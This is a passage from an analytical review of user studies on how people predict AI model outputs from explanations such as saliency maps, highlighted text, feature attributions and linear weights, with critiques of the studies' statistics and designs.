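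The studies' results may differ because the maps in the 2021 study came from the original ResNet-50, while participants were predicting a modified version with a different final layer. In the 2022 study, the maps came from the same classifier that participants were predicting. This is only a guess, since the photographs and participants also differed.

### Familiar and unfamiliar pictures

The 2021 study also measured how familiar each pair of categories was by asking seven people whether they could tell the two apart. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, but fewer can tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier. On familiar pairs, participants matched the classifier more often when it was right, and less often when it was wrong, than they did on unfamiliar pairs.

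Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence of projection, because people seem to expect the classifier to be right about pictures that they find easy themselves. But people who believe that classifiers are accurate would produce the same pattern, because they can pick the correct label only when they know it. Neither study asked participants to label the photographs themselves, which might have helped to distinguish projection from a belief that classifiers are accurate. This problem doesn't affect the 2022 theory, because its prior comes from the control group's answers, whatever the reason for them.

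Maps weakened the effect of familiarity. On familiar pictures, they led people to predict more of the classifier's errors but fewer of its correct answers. According to the theory, predictions of errors improved because someone who knows barns and flagpoles would circle a different part of the picture for each, and can compare the map with both. Someone who doesn't know terriers would circle the same dog for both breeds, so the map matches both choices equally well and can't change the person's guess.

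The loss on correct answers is harder to explain. If the classifier recognised a barn by its walls and roof, the map should look like what people would draw for a barn and make them more confident. Yang, Folke and Shafto point out that a classifier sometimes relies on strange features even when its answer is right, and a map that shows this could mislead people. People would also do worse on correct answers if the maps made them doubt the classifier in general.

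Example photographs affected predictions differently from maps. Examples counted as helpful if the simulated learner would reach the classifier's answer from them with a probability above 0.8. Helpful examples improved predictions when the classifier was right but had no clear effect when it was wrong. They seemed to be most useful for unfamiliar categories, such as silky terriers, perhaps because they showed people what those categories look like. Participants who saw examples of any kind, including randomly chosen ones, did no better overall than participants who saw none.

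### Would maps help with a more accurate classifier?

Maps helped people in the 2022 study on average, but that study used far more errors than anyone would meet when using a good classifier. If a classifier is right on a share a of the photographs, and the two changes in the table stay the same, the overall change in match rate is

0.14 × (1 − a) − 0.03 × a.

In the study, the classifier was right in 30 of 89 cases, so a was about 0.34, which gives the observed gain of 0.08. For a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time, the maps would cause a loss of about 0.01 (0.014 − 0.027). The gains and losses cancel when a = 0.14/0.17, so on these figures maps would stop helping once the classifier was right about 82 per cent of the time.

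The same calculation with the 2021 figures gives a break-even point of 64 per cent. For a classifier that was right 90 per cent of the time, people's predictions would be nearly 5 percentage points less accurate with the explanations than without them. The loss on correct answers was clearer in the 2021 study, but its explanations combined maps with examples, so the maps alone may not have caused it.

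The 82 per cent is very uncertain because the change of −0.03 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the true value could plausibly lie between −0.11 and +0.05. At −0.11, the break-even point would be 56 per cent. If the true change is zero or positive, there is no break-even point, and maps help however accurate the classifier is, though only barely if it is almost never wrong.

The calculation also holds only if the two changes would be the same for a better classifier, and they may well not be. A better classifier might make subtler errors that are harder to spot from its maps. When it was right, its maps might look more sensible and cause less needless doubt. People who used it for a while would also notice that it was usually right, whereas participants in the 2021 study got no feedback.

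Nor is the overall match rate always what matters. Someone whose job is to catch a classifier's errors might happily accept a slightly lower match rate in return for foreseeing 47 of every 100 errors instead of 33. Still, a gain measured on a set of photographs that are mostly errors is not evidence of a gain in ordinary use. (How researchers should choose their test cases is a question of study design.)

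### Do people discount explanations that contradict them?

In the theory, a map changes the odds by the same factor whether or not it favours the label the person already expected. This would not hold if people had confirmation bias, the tendency to give evidence more weight when it supports what they already believe.

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, looked for this bias among 153 German property experts. The experts first stated how much they thought three attributes add to an apartment's asking price per square metre: its city, whether it has a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Then they estimated the prices of eight apartments. For this task, one group saw an AI's price predictions and their SHAP values, a kind of feature attribution that divides a prediction among the features. Everyone then stated their beliefs about the three attributes again,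 without any help.

Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if it agreed with the expert about whether an attribute raises or lowers the price. Each extra €100 in the SHAP value went with a final belief about €30 higher when the explanation contradicted the expert, and €47 higher when it confirmed the expert's belief. The gap was much larger for beliefs the experts held confidently (€15 against €45) than for less confident beliefs (€34 against €45), where the difference could be due to chance.

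They argue that a person who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with what they already believed. This is true if the person knows how reliable the AI is. But an expert who is sure that balconies raise prices, and sees an unfamiliar program lower its estimate for an apartment because it has one, has reason to think the program is less reliable. The expert could then sensibly give its explanation less weight, especially if the belief rests on years of experience. The difference in weight between agreeing and disagreeing explanations is larger for confident beliefs, which fits this account as well as it fits confirmation bias.

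Another of their experiments, first described in a working paper also titled *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), had similar results for laypeople. In this experiment, 607 people saw ten traits of each borrower and decided whether to invest. Before they had any help, they relied most on agreeableness. LIME explanations then showed them that an AI gave agreeableness little weight and gave the most weight to competitiveness, which counted against a borrower. While people could see the explanations, they relied less on agreeableness and more on competitiveness. Once the explanations were gone, they still held competitiveness against borrowers, as they had to some extent at the start, but they went back to relying on agreeableness.

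The explanations also made people worse investors. People made the higher-paying choice in 63.1 per cent of decisions when they saw only the AI's prediction, but in 57.5 per cent when they also saw the explanations. They had become so wary of highly competitive borrowers that they often refused to invest even when the AI correctly predicted repayment.

In the working paper, people who thought the AI was accurate were more willing to learn from it, as one would expect if people weigh an explanation by how reliable its source is. But even they didn't stop treating agreeableness as important. If confirmation bias were the reason, the people who had ranked agreeableness as the most important trait should have been the most reluctant to change. They were more reluctant, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

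Both experiments measured what people believed about apartments or borrowers, but did not test whether they could predict the model's outputs. Someone can learn from an explanation that a model ignores agreeableness and predict its outputs perfectly, yet still think the model is wrong to ignore it. The investors may have thought this way, since they followed the explanations for as long as they could see them. So confirmation bias in people's beliefs about the world doesn't necessarily make them worse at predicting a model.

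An explanation might still affect people's predictions indirectly. People who project predict a model from their own beliefs, so an explanation that changes those beliefs will also change what they expect the model to do, including in cases the explanation didn't cover. The property experts applied what they had learned to a new setting. Their explanations had covered only Frankfurt and Cologne, where a low share of Green voters went with lower prices. They later priced an apartment in a district with few Green voters in Chemnitz, a much smaller city with a very different market. Their average estimate was €3,140 per square metre, compared with €5,141 among experts who had seen the AI's predictions without explanations.

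Research on AI advice without explanations has produced mixed results. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed themselves with the help of an AI. Their confidence rose substantially when the AI agreed with them and fell only slightly, on average, when it disagreed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Its 377 participants revised their beliefs more when an AI's recommendation strongly contradicted them, and hardly at all when it agreed with what they already firmly believed. But Bayes' rule would also produce this kind of pattern, because a person who is already 95 per cent sure can gain at most five percentage points of confidence.

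*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) comes closer to testing prediction, because it measured people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy. People revised these beliefs in the right direction, but only half as much as Bayes' rule requires.

Researchers couldn't use the theory of saliency maps to detect such caution. Yang, Folke and Shafto chose λ to fit people's answers, so if everyone gave each map half the weight it deserved, λ would come out half as large. The theory assumes that people combine a map with their expectations in a Bayesian way, but not that they give the map enough weight. Researchers could use it to detect confirmation bias by fitting one λ to maps that favour the expected label and another to maps that go against it. Yang, Folke and Shafto fitted a single λ to all the photographs, so their results don't show whether people discount a saliency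 map that contradicts their expectations.

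## Do people see in a highlighted text what the highlighting shows?

The Bayesian theory of saliency maps assumes that people see the shading as it is and differ only in what they conclude from it. Researchers have checked this assumption for highlighted text by asking people how important a coloured word was to the model. The answers depend mostly on the colour, but also on unrelated things such as the word's length.

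### Rating randomly coloured words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from customer reviews. A red background behind each word supposedly showed how important it was to a model that labels sentences positive or negative. For each sentence, participants rated the importance of one randomly chosen word from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important"), giving 7,500 ratings in total. For example, they rated how important "Don" was in "Great Service, Thanks Don."

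In fact no model had produced the colours. The researchers gave every word a random score between 0 and 1, with new scores for each participant. A real sentiment model would tend to give "horrible" a high score, so people who rated it highly could be responding to either the colour or the word. With random scores, "horrible" is as likely to be pale as dark. If people rate it higher than "table" in the same shade, the difference must come from the readers.

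There is no correct rating for a given shade, so the researchers couldn't count errors. Instead, they tested whether words of the same shade received different ratings depending on other properties. They used a mixed model, a statistical method that treats each rating as the visible result of a hidden score:

hidden score = effect of colour + effect of word length + effect of sentence length + … + the participant's own habits + chance.

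Cut-offs turn the hidden score into a rating. In this study, a score below −1 gives a rating of 1, a score between −1 and 1.31 gives a 2, and so on, up to a 7 for scores above 9.22. One step on the rating scale therefore covers about two points of hidden score. The method lets each effect follow a curve, but flattens any curve that the data don't support. It also estimates a separate baseline and sensitivity to colour for each participant, so that people who rate everything highly don't distort the other estimates.

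### What besides colour changes the ratings

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, which rose steadily as the colour got darker, except among the very darkest shades. Some people treated very pale words as if they had no colour. One person gave a pale surname a rating of 1 and commented that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name".

Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters. All the letters had the same width, so the red box behind "wonderful" was three times as wide as the box behind "bad". Schuff and colleagues think people respond to the amount of colour as well as its shade. That explanation doesn't account for the fall in ratings for words of more than eight letters.

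People also compared each word with the others in its sentence, and rated a given shade higher when it was among the darkest there. One participant counted four shades in "Absolutely amazing job!", saw that "Absolutely" was the third darkest, and gave it a 3. This is a strange way to use a seven-point scale, but comparing words isn't necessarily a mistake, since readers often want to know which words mattered most.

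Ratings were lower in longer sentences, perhaps for a similar reason. A word with a score of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of being the darkest in a two-word sentence, but only a 4 per cent chance in a ten-word sentence. A longer sentence usually contains a darker word, which may discourage people from giving a high rating. But the mixed model already adjusts for rank, so rank alone can't be the reason.

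Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people at first saved high ratings for stronger colours that might come later. The researchers had left out a practice round to measure such learning effects. Ratings were still rising at the end of the session, so a few practice items might not have removed the effect.

Finally, people gave higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative sentiment. Schuff and colleagues explain this by attribute substitution, which means unknowingly answering an easier question in place of a hard one. People may have judged how important a word was to them instead of how important it was to the model. One participant rated the full stop in "Room was amazing." a 3 despite its red colour, because they saw no reason why it should matter.

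That participant may have had a point. Random colours often make a full stop dark red and a word like "amazing" pale, which gives people good reason to doubt the colours and rely more on their own knowledge of sentiment. They might do this less with colours from a real model, so the study may exaggerate the effect of sentiment.

### Do the effects replicate?

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with a supposed fact-checking model and 25 people, who gave 3,750 ratings. A third study used English reviews again, with scores computed from a real sentiment model by integrated gradients. This method measures how the output responds as the input changes gradually from a blank text to the real one. Sixty people gave 9,000 ratings, split equally between the original colours and two alternative displays.

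Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) then ran two more experiments for *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. Both used 150 Wikipedia sentences and a fact-checking task. Sixty-four people saw random scores, and 36 saw SHAP values from a real language model.

The table shows which influences were statistically significant in the five experiments. For the third experiment, it includes only the results with the original colours. A dash means the researchers did not report a test.

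| Influence on ratings | English reviews, random scores | German, random scores | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Drift over the session | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Rank of the word's shade | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Word's sentiment | yes | – | no | – | – |
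| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |

Word length was the only factor that affected ratings in every experiment, but the shape of its effect varied. In German, ratings levelled off at about 15 letters instead of falling after eight. Drift appeared in four of the five experiments. The third study's analysis also adjusted for the order in which people saw the displays, which may have absorbed some of the drift.

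The evidence for sentence length is much weaker, and the evidence for sentiment comes mainly from the first experiment. Sentiment just missed significance in the third (p = 0.06), which had only 3,000 ratings with the original colours. A real sentiment model also tends to score emotional words highly, so it is harder to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its colour. (Jacovi and colleagues write that capital letters mattered in both of their experiments, but their table gives p = 0.71 for the one with SHAP values.)

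The German study may show attribute substitution in a different task. Time expressions such as "today" scored 1.70 points higher than punctuation marks, and numbers scored 1.39 points higher. A rating step was worth about 1.7 points, so both differences are roughly a full step. Someone checking facts would naturally look at dates and figures. Words in all capitals also scored about one step higher than lower-case words, but this estimate is very imprecise.

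### When "New" changes the importance of "York"

Jacovi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the colour of a neighbouring word affects a word's rating. The two words in "New York" form one name, but most explanations of this kind score each word separately. A dark "New" might make "York" seem more important. The researchers treated two neighbouring words as a phrase if they belonged together grammatically and often occurred together in a large collection of Wikipedia sentences. They estimated the effects of left and right neighbours separately, within phrases and outside them.

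With random scores, a darker left neighbour in the same phrase raised a word's rating, provided the word itself was neither very pale nor very dark. The researchers call this assimilation. Right neighbours in the same phrase had no significant effect. A darker neighbour outside the phrase lowered the rating, an effect called contrast. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people look at a phrase as a whole, which blends its parts, but compare unrelated words one by one.

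These effects are small compared with that of the word's own colour. Their F statistics, which measure how clearly the data support an effect, range from 0 to 1.5, against 581 for colour. Jacovi and colleagues don't report the effects in rating steps. They tested four kinds of neighbour, and only the contrast from unrelated left neighbours (p = 0.002) would still be significant after a strict correction for four tests, not the assimilation in phrases like "New York" (p = 0.04).

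In the experiment with SHAP values, left neighbours had no significant effect, and right neighbours mattered only within a phrase, where they produced assimilation for pale words and contrast for moderately dark ones. The researchers suspect that these results differ from those with random scores because the SHAP values of neighbouring words are related. Together, the experiments suggest that neighbours can influence ratings, but not that any particular neighbour does so reliably.

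### Correcting the colours or using bars instead

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the distortions. One, colour correction, changes each word's shade to offset the error that the mixed model predicts. Suppose the model predicts a hidden score of 5.0 for "thanks" in its sentence, but 4.2 for a word of the same shade in a neutral setting. The difference of 0.8 suggests that people will overestimate "thanks", so the method makes it paler. If the difference were negative, the method would make the word darker. Each change affects how the other words rank, so the method goes through the sentence many times, making smaller and smaller adjustments.

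Bar charts show the same scores as bars of equal width, separate from the text. A word no longer gets more colour just because it is long, and readers can compare each bar with a fixed top and bottom.

The third study, which used integrated gradients, compared both alternatives with the original colours. The table shows which influences remained significant in each display.

| Influence on ratings | Original colours | Corrected colours | Bar chart |
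|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | no |
| Drift over the session | no | no | yes |
| Sentence length | no | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's score | yes | yes | yes |
| Word's sentiment | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | no | yes |

Bar charts removed the effect of word length, which supports the idea that the size of the coloured area caused that effect. But the bars didn't stop people from comparing words within a sentence, although the researchers had hoped they would. People apparently make such comparisons even when they have a fixed scale. Ratings of the bars also started high and fell over the session, though this drift did not differ significantly from that with the original colours.

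Colour correction did less well. The mixed model predicted that it would remove between 76 and 100 per cent of the distortion in the researchers' example sentences. With real readers, word length still had an effect, and the effects of sentence length, sentiment and capital letters became significant. Neither the corrected nor the original colours showed significant drift in that study, though Schuff and colleagues count the absence of drift with the corrected colours as a success.

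One reason may be the choice of neutral reference. The researchers generated thousands of random combinations of word and sentence properties and chose the one with the median predicted rating, which was a negative word of about 25 letters in a sentence of about four words. Most ordinary words may have seemed underestimated by comparison, so the method would have darkened them. People did rate words about 0.7 of a step higher with the corrected colours than with the original colours. A more typical reference word might give better results.

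### Does a misread highlight lead to a wrong prediction?

All these experiments measured how important people thought a word was, and none had them predict the model's output. A misreading leads to a wrong prediction only if it changes which output the reader thinks is more likely.

If "Friendly" and "bad" are equally red in the invented review "Friendly staff, bad food", the longer word may seem more important, and the reader may wrongly predict a positive label. If "bad" is much redder, length probably won't change the prediction. Colour affects ratings far more than anything else, so these distortions should matter mainly when the evidence for the two labels is nearly balanced.

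Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) describe a similar chain for pictures in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*. A person looks at a picture and its saliency map, judges whether the map fits an object such as a beagle, and then predicts whether the model will label the picture "beagle". The researchers tested the judgement of fit using heatmaps, contour lines and simple masks that divide the picture into important and unimportant areas, and found that the type of display affected it. People also accepted maps that extended past the edge of the object more readily than maps that covered only part of it. The experiment didn't test the last step, so it doesn't show whether the display would have changed anyone's prediction.

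In a 2021 study of ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues showed people the same saliency maps in one of two displays and asked them to predict the classifier's answers. One group of 209 people saw the important areas marked by colours laid over the photograph, and another group of 203 saw the unimportant areas blurred. The two groups' predictions did not differ significantly. People may have understood both displays equally well, or they may have misread them in ways that hardly affected their predictions.

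The map itself often makes little difference to what people do. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps on images, found that more of them showed no effect on performance than showed a benefit. If a map has no effect, changing its appearance may not have one either. In the study by Yang and colleagues, however, the maps did change people's predictions.

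*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) comes closest to testing the link for text. Its sentiment classifier looks up each word's score in a dictionary and labels a sentence positive if the scores add up to more than zero. It handles negation badly, and labels "Wasn't good..." positive. Participants saw 20 example sentences with the classifier's answers, half of them wrong, and then predicted its answers to new sentences. Some saw the word scores as a heatmap, some as bars, and some not at all. These were the scores the classifier used, so any problem had to come from the display or the reader.

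Whether people saw heatmaps or bars had no significant effect on how many answers they predicted correctly (p = 0.24). But only 50 people saw each display, and half of each group could also try out sentences of their own. A comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of more than about half a standard deviation, and an effect of word length on predictions would probably be smaller. Participants also didn't rate how important each word seemed, so the study can't show whether those who misread the display predicted worse.

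Heatmaps made the classifier seem more predictable than bars did, but people who saw heatmaps didn't predict it significantly better. Hase and Bansal likewise found that people's ratings of an explanation didn't indicate how much it helped them predict the model.

In other versions of the task, which showed no explanations, Schuff, Adel and Vu added random noise to the classifier's word scores. This made people's predictions clearly worse, but people found the classifier no less predictable. The researchers suspect that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive, and so felt they understood the classifier when they didn't.

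## How do people work out a prediction from feature weights?

A reader who understands every weight correctly still has to work out the prediction. For a linear model this takes only multiplication and addition, but few people do the full calculation. The rest leave out features, judge sizes by eye or start from an answer they remember, and these shortcuts can lead them to the wrong prediction.

### Pricing one apartment

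Take the apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Suppose that, besides its $350,000 for every bathroom, the model adds $1,000 per square foot and subtracts a fixed $260,000. (These two figures are only for illustration, but they reproduce the model's actual prediction of $1.5 million.) The full calculation is

bathrooms: 3 × 350,000 = 1,050,000

area: 726 × 1,000 = 726,000

fixed amount: −260,000

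total: 1,516,000

People can save effort by ignoring features with small weights, but those features can still contribute a lot to the prediction. Area has a weight of only $1,000, compared with $350,000 for bathrooms, but it adds more to this price than two bathrooms do. A reader who ignored area would predict $790,000, about half the right answer.

Another method is to count the features that raise the price and those that lower it. The model prices an apartment with one bathroom and 1,110 square feet at $1.2 million. Compared with that one, our apartment has two extra bathrooms, which add $700,000, and less space, which takes off $384,000, so the count is a tie. If the model also took off $20,000 because the subway is far away and $20,000 because the apartment has been on the market for months, three features would lower the price and one would raise it, but the total would still be $276,000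 above $1.2 million.

A reader could also start from a familiar price and adjust it. Someone who considers $1.2 million normal for the area and adds $100,000 for the unusual number of bathrooms ends up $200,000 too low. Psychologists call this tendency to stay too close to the starting number "anchoring".

### Two weights or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how much information about a model people can use. They recruited 1,250 people and showed 998 of them one of four displays of a model that predicted apartment prices. The model used two features (bathrooms and area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The other 252 people saw no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the predicted prices were the same in all four displays for every apartment but one. Participants first studied ten apartments with the model's prices, so even those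 who couldn't see the weights had examples to learn from.

People who saw two weights predicted the model's prices more accurately than the other three groups (p < 0.001). The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. Seeing eight weights did not help. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, people who saw eight weights predicted the model less accurately than the other groups, including people who saw no weights.

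The researchers gave both models the same fixed amount and the same weights for bathrooms and area. On the ten ordinary apartments in the test, the other six features together never changed the price once it was rounded to the nearest $100,000. People with eight weights could therefore have ignored those six and done as well as people with two, but they couldn't have known this without first working out the six contributions.

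### Apartments that the model gets badly wrong

The test ended with two unusual apartments that the model priced far too high. Visible weights made it harder for people to notice the mistakes when they estimated the sale prices, although the researchers had expected the weights to help. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). Those with two visible weights estimated $1.48 million on average, close to the model's $1.5 million.

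The other unusual apartment, a real one, had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model estimated its sale price more accurately than people with one, and people who could see the model's weights were the least accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. People who could see two weights had just guessed the model's price accurately, and may have anchored on that high guess. Or they may have been too busy with the numbers to notice that the apartment was strange. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse. Either reason could explain that. In a fourth experiment, people didn't guess the model's price, and seeing the weights still made them worse, unless a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.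 This favours the second reason, since people had no guess of their own to anchor on and the message was enough to help them.

In all these results, people were estimating the sale price, not the model's output. These results show that someone can predict a model's output well and still fail to notice when the model is wrong.

### Adding up scores for a single case

The apartment weights apply to every apartment, but many explanations give scores that apply to only one case. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people use such scores to predict a model's output. It used three datasets, on wine, forests and people's incomes, with five features each. The model sorted each case into one of two categories with neutral names such as "Type 1" and "Type 2", which gave participants less chance to answer from their own idea of a good wine.

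Some people saw no explanation. Some saw importance scores, which show how strongly each feature supported the model's output but leave out evidence against it. Others saw signed attributions, with red bars for features that favoured one category and blue bars for those that favoured the other.

The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud, and found four strategies:

- Some students settled on a few features that seemed to matter in general, and looked for similar cases in memory. This ignores the explanation.
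- Some looked at the features with the highest scores in this case, and recalled cases with similar values for those features.
- Some added up the scores. With importance scores, they first had to remember which category each feature favoured.
- A few looked for patterns in the importance scores alone, such as "Type 1 if vinegar matters more than alcohol", and ignored the wine's actual values.

Everyone who saw signed attributions added them up, at least roughly. One student just checked whether there was more blue than red.

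The main experiment had 335 online participants. They practised on ten cases with feedback in each of two sessions, and then predicted the model's output with the explanation and without it. The match rates were:

| Explanation | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Importance scores, visible | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Importance scores, hidden after practice | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
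| Signed attributions, visible | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Signed attributions, hidden after practice | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Much of the apparent success of signed attributions is leakage. The scores add up, exactly or approximately, to the model's output, so a person can read off the answer by comparing the red and blue bars. On the forest data, people matched the model 95 per cent of the time with the bars. Without them, they matched it 57 per cent of the time, no better than people who had never seen an explanation.

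Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that practising with either kind of explanation still helped people after the explanation was removed, but their pairwise tests give little support for this. Of the six comparisons with people who saw no explanation, only the one for importance scores on the wine data is significant.

### Which strategies work?

People in the main experiment didn't say how they reached their answers, so the researchers wrote a small program for each strategy and looked for the one that best reproduced each person's answers. Most of the programs work from memory. Each remembered case counts towards its own category with a weight of

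exp(−α × distance) / √(time since the person saw it),

where the distance is small if the case resembles the new one, and α says how quickly resemblance fades. The probability of predicting a category is its share of the total weight. Suppose a person remembers an identical wine of Type 2 from 16 units of time ago, which has a weight of 1/4. They also remember a less similar wine of Type 1 from one unit ago, with a weight of 0.1. They then predict Type 2 with a probability of 0.25/0.35, or 71 per cent. If they have forgotten the older wine, they predict Type 1.

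Among people who could see importance scores, the program that adds up the scores was the best fit for 37 to 39 per cent of sessions, and the one that ignores the explanation was the best fit for 22 to 35 per cent. The people who seemed to be adding up matched the model significantly more often on all three datasets. Adding up is probably the better strategy, but the comparison is partly circular because the researchers inferred each person's strategy from the same answers they scored. Anyone who answers well for any reason will seem to have a good strategy. Assigning strategies at random would avoid this problem.

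The programs also describe people less well than the paper claims. With signed attributions, they match people's answers more closely than a small neural network does, but they have more adjustable parameters. BIC is a score that penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. The programs score 25.7 and the network 21.3, yet the paper marks 25.7 as the best result.

### Trading accuracy for time

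Why would anyone use a strategy that works less well? In Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, the same three researchers propose that people weigh accuracy against time. Their program, CoXAM, gives each strategy the value

value = chance of matching the model − γ × expected time in seconds.

The number γ is how much accuracy the person would give up to save one second. In an invented example, careful calculation matches the model 85 per cent of the time and takes 16 seconds, while judging by eye matches it 75 per cent of the time and takes 6 seconds. If γ is 0.005, calculation has a value of 0.85 − 0.005 × 16 = 0.77 and judging by eye has a value of 0.72, so the person calculates. If γ is 0.02, the values are 0.53 and 0.63, so the person judges by eye. The two methods have equal value when γ is 0.01.

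CoXAM allows one second for reading a number and two for each step of mental arithmetic. At those rates, working out a prediction from the apartment model takes 13 seconds with two weights (five numbers to read and four steps) and 49 seconds with eight. Few online workers would spend the extra 36 seconds on every apartment.

Decision time also depends on how much the features agree. CoXAM measures this by dividing the net total by the sum of the contributions' absolute values. The result is 1 if every feature points the same way, and the person decides quickly and reliably. If the features nearly cancel out, the result is close to 0, and the person decides slowly and is close to guessing.

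The researchers identified the strategies from 24 students who thought aloud while predicting how a model would classify wines or mushrooms. Each student used both a table of weights, which were the same for every case, and a decision tree, which is a branching set of rules. With the weights, some students roughly multiplied values by weights and added the results, usually for the largest features only. Others remembered whether each weight was positive or negative and looked at a bar that showed whether the feature's value was high or low, without multiplying. With the tree, students followed the branches.

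The researchers then tested CoXAM on 340 online participants. They had excluded another 300 who failed questions about the display, so these results come from the people who understood it best. Hiding the tree lowered the match rate from 79 to 64 per cent for mushrooms and from 75 to 64 per cent for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, perhaps because people had memorised what they needed or had never used the exact numbers.

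CoXAM can explain why the same person might calculate in one task and judge by eye in another. In its simulations, judging by eye matched the wine classifier 73 per cent of the time and rough calculation only 48 per cent, because the wine data contain large values that are hard to multiply. For mushrooms, calculation was more accurate, at 63 per cent against 53. CoXAM mostly selected the more accurate strategy in each case. When it had both feature weights and a decision tree for wine, it usually followed the tree, which was slightly less accurate than judging by eye but took about 9 seconds instead of 11.

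CoXAM also had to predict which feature a person would change to make the classifier give the other answer. This is the older sense of "counterfactual prediction". Some students repeated a change they had made before. By CoXAM's estimate, people who saw only a tree did this on about 43 per cent of trials, although it was the least successful strategy.

CoXAM's average match rates in forward prediction were close to the participants' across 12 conditions, with a correlation of 0.91 and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. But the researchers had already fitted three numbers to each person's answers, so the close match is weaker evidence that CoXAM describes real people than it seems.

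CoXAM is weaker at predicting individual answers. For people who saw weights, it has a BIC (lower is better) of 50.9 for wine and 54.1 for mushrooms. A program that calculated the answer exactly from the weights scores 59.7 and 77.7, so people clearly weren't calculating it exactly. But a program that tossed a coin on all 40 trials would score 55.5, so CoXAM is only slightly better than a coin for wine and hardly better for mushrooms.

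Bin Rawshan and colleagues also did not try to match how long people took. CoXAM shows that a trade-off between accuracy and time could produce results like these, but the role of time is still an assumption.

### Feeling that one understands

People who use shortcuts may not realise how little they have learned. Psychologists call a general form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people who had seen explanations of single cases.

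Their participants studied a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Red and blue shading showed how much each feature had raised or lowered that estimate, measured by SHAP values. Participants could load more requests or invent their own. They then wrote down how the model worked, predicted its output in eight questions, and saw how they had done. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people did this with a researcher present, and 107 did it alone online. Their average ratings were:

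| Stage | With a researcher | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the model's estimates only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People with a researcher present answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, and people on their own 2.66. Guessing would give 1.86.

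The scores were poor partly because a single case can't show how features combine. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, so the same feature could matter a lot for one borrower and hardly at all for another. All six participants who thought aloud noticed this, but they often misjudged how much it mattered. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risks, and missed that gender also played a part. Some assumed that if two dependants raised the risk, more would raise it further.

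The evidence for an illusion of understanding is mixed. In the original research, people became less confident when they tried to explain how objects such as bicycles and crossbows work. With feature weights, this happened only when a researcher was present. People working alone stayed confident until they saw their marks. Lowering one's rating after a bad mark is sensible, so that drop need not indicate an illusion.

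Explanations also seem to have caused only a small part of the overconfidence. People on their own rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, and their rating rose by 0.42 afterwards. Even that rise could come from the extra time with the table, because no comparison group spent the same time without explanations.

### Bias, or too little time and memory?

Errors caused by limited time or memory should shrink when people have more time, fewer numbers to handle, or a reminder. Biases, such as projection or confirmation bias, push answers in a particular direction and should persist even when the arithmetic is easy.

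By this test, several results suggest limits. People predicted the apartment model's prices better with two weights than with eight, although the prices were the same in both cases. They did worse with a decision tree when they had to remember it. Seeing the weights made people do worse on unusual apartments, but a short message was enough to undo the harm.

Anchoring looks more like a bias. On both unusual apartments, people who saw any model's price gave higher estimates than people who saw none, whether or not they had weights to work through. Overconfidence also has a direction, and extra time did little to improve what people knew. Participants with a researcher present explored the loan explanations for 9.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes for those on their own, and got almost the same number of questions right. (The two groups came from different places, so time wasn't the only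 difference.)

People who look for patterns in importance scores alone misunderstand what the scores mean. They could make this mistake even with unlimited time and a perfect memory, so it fits neither description.

Bias and limits can also combine. Someone who finds the sum too long may give their own answer instead, and their error will look like projection even though lack of time caused it. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving some people more time, or paying them for each correct prediction, and seeing whether the errors shrink. None of these studies did so, and all of them paid their online workers a fixed amount.

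## What do people conclude from a few answers they have seen?

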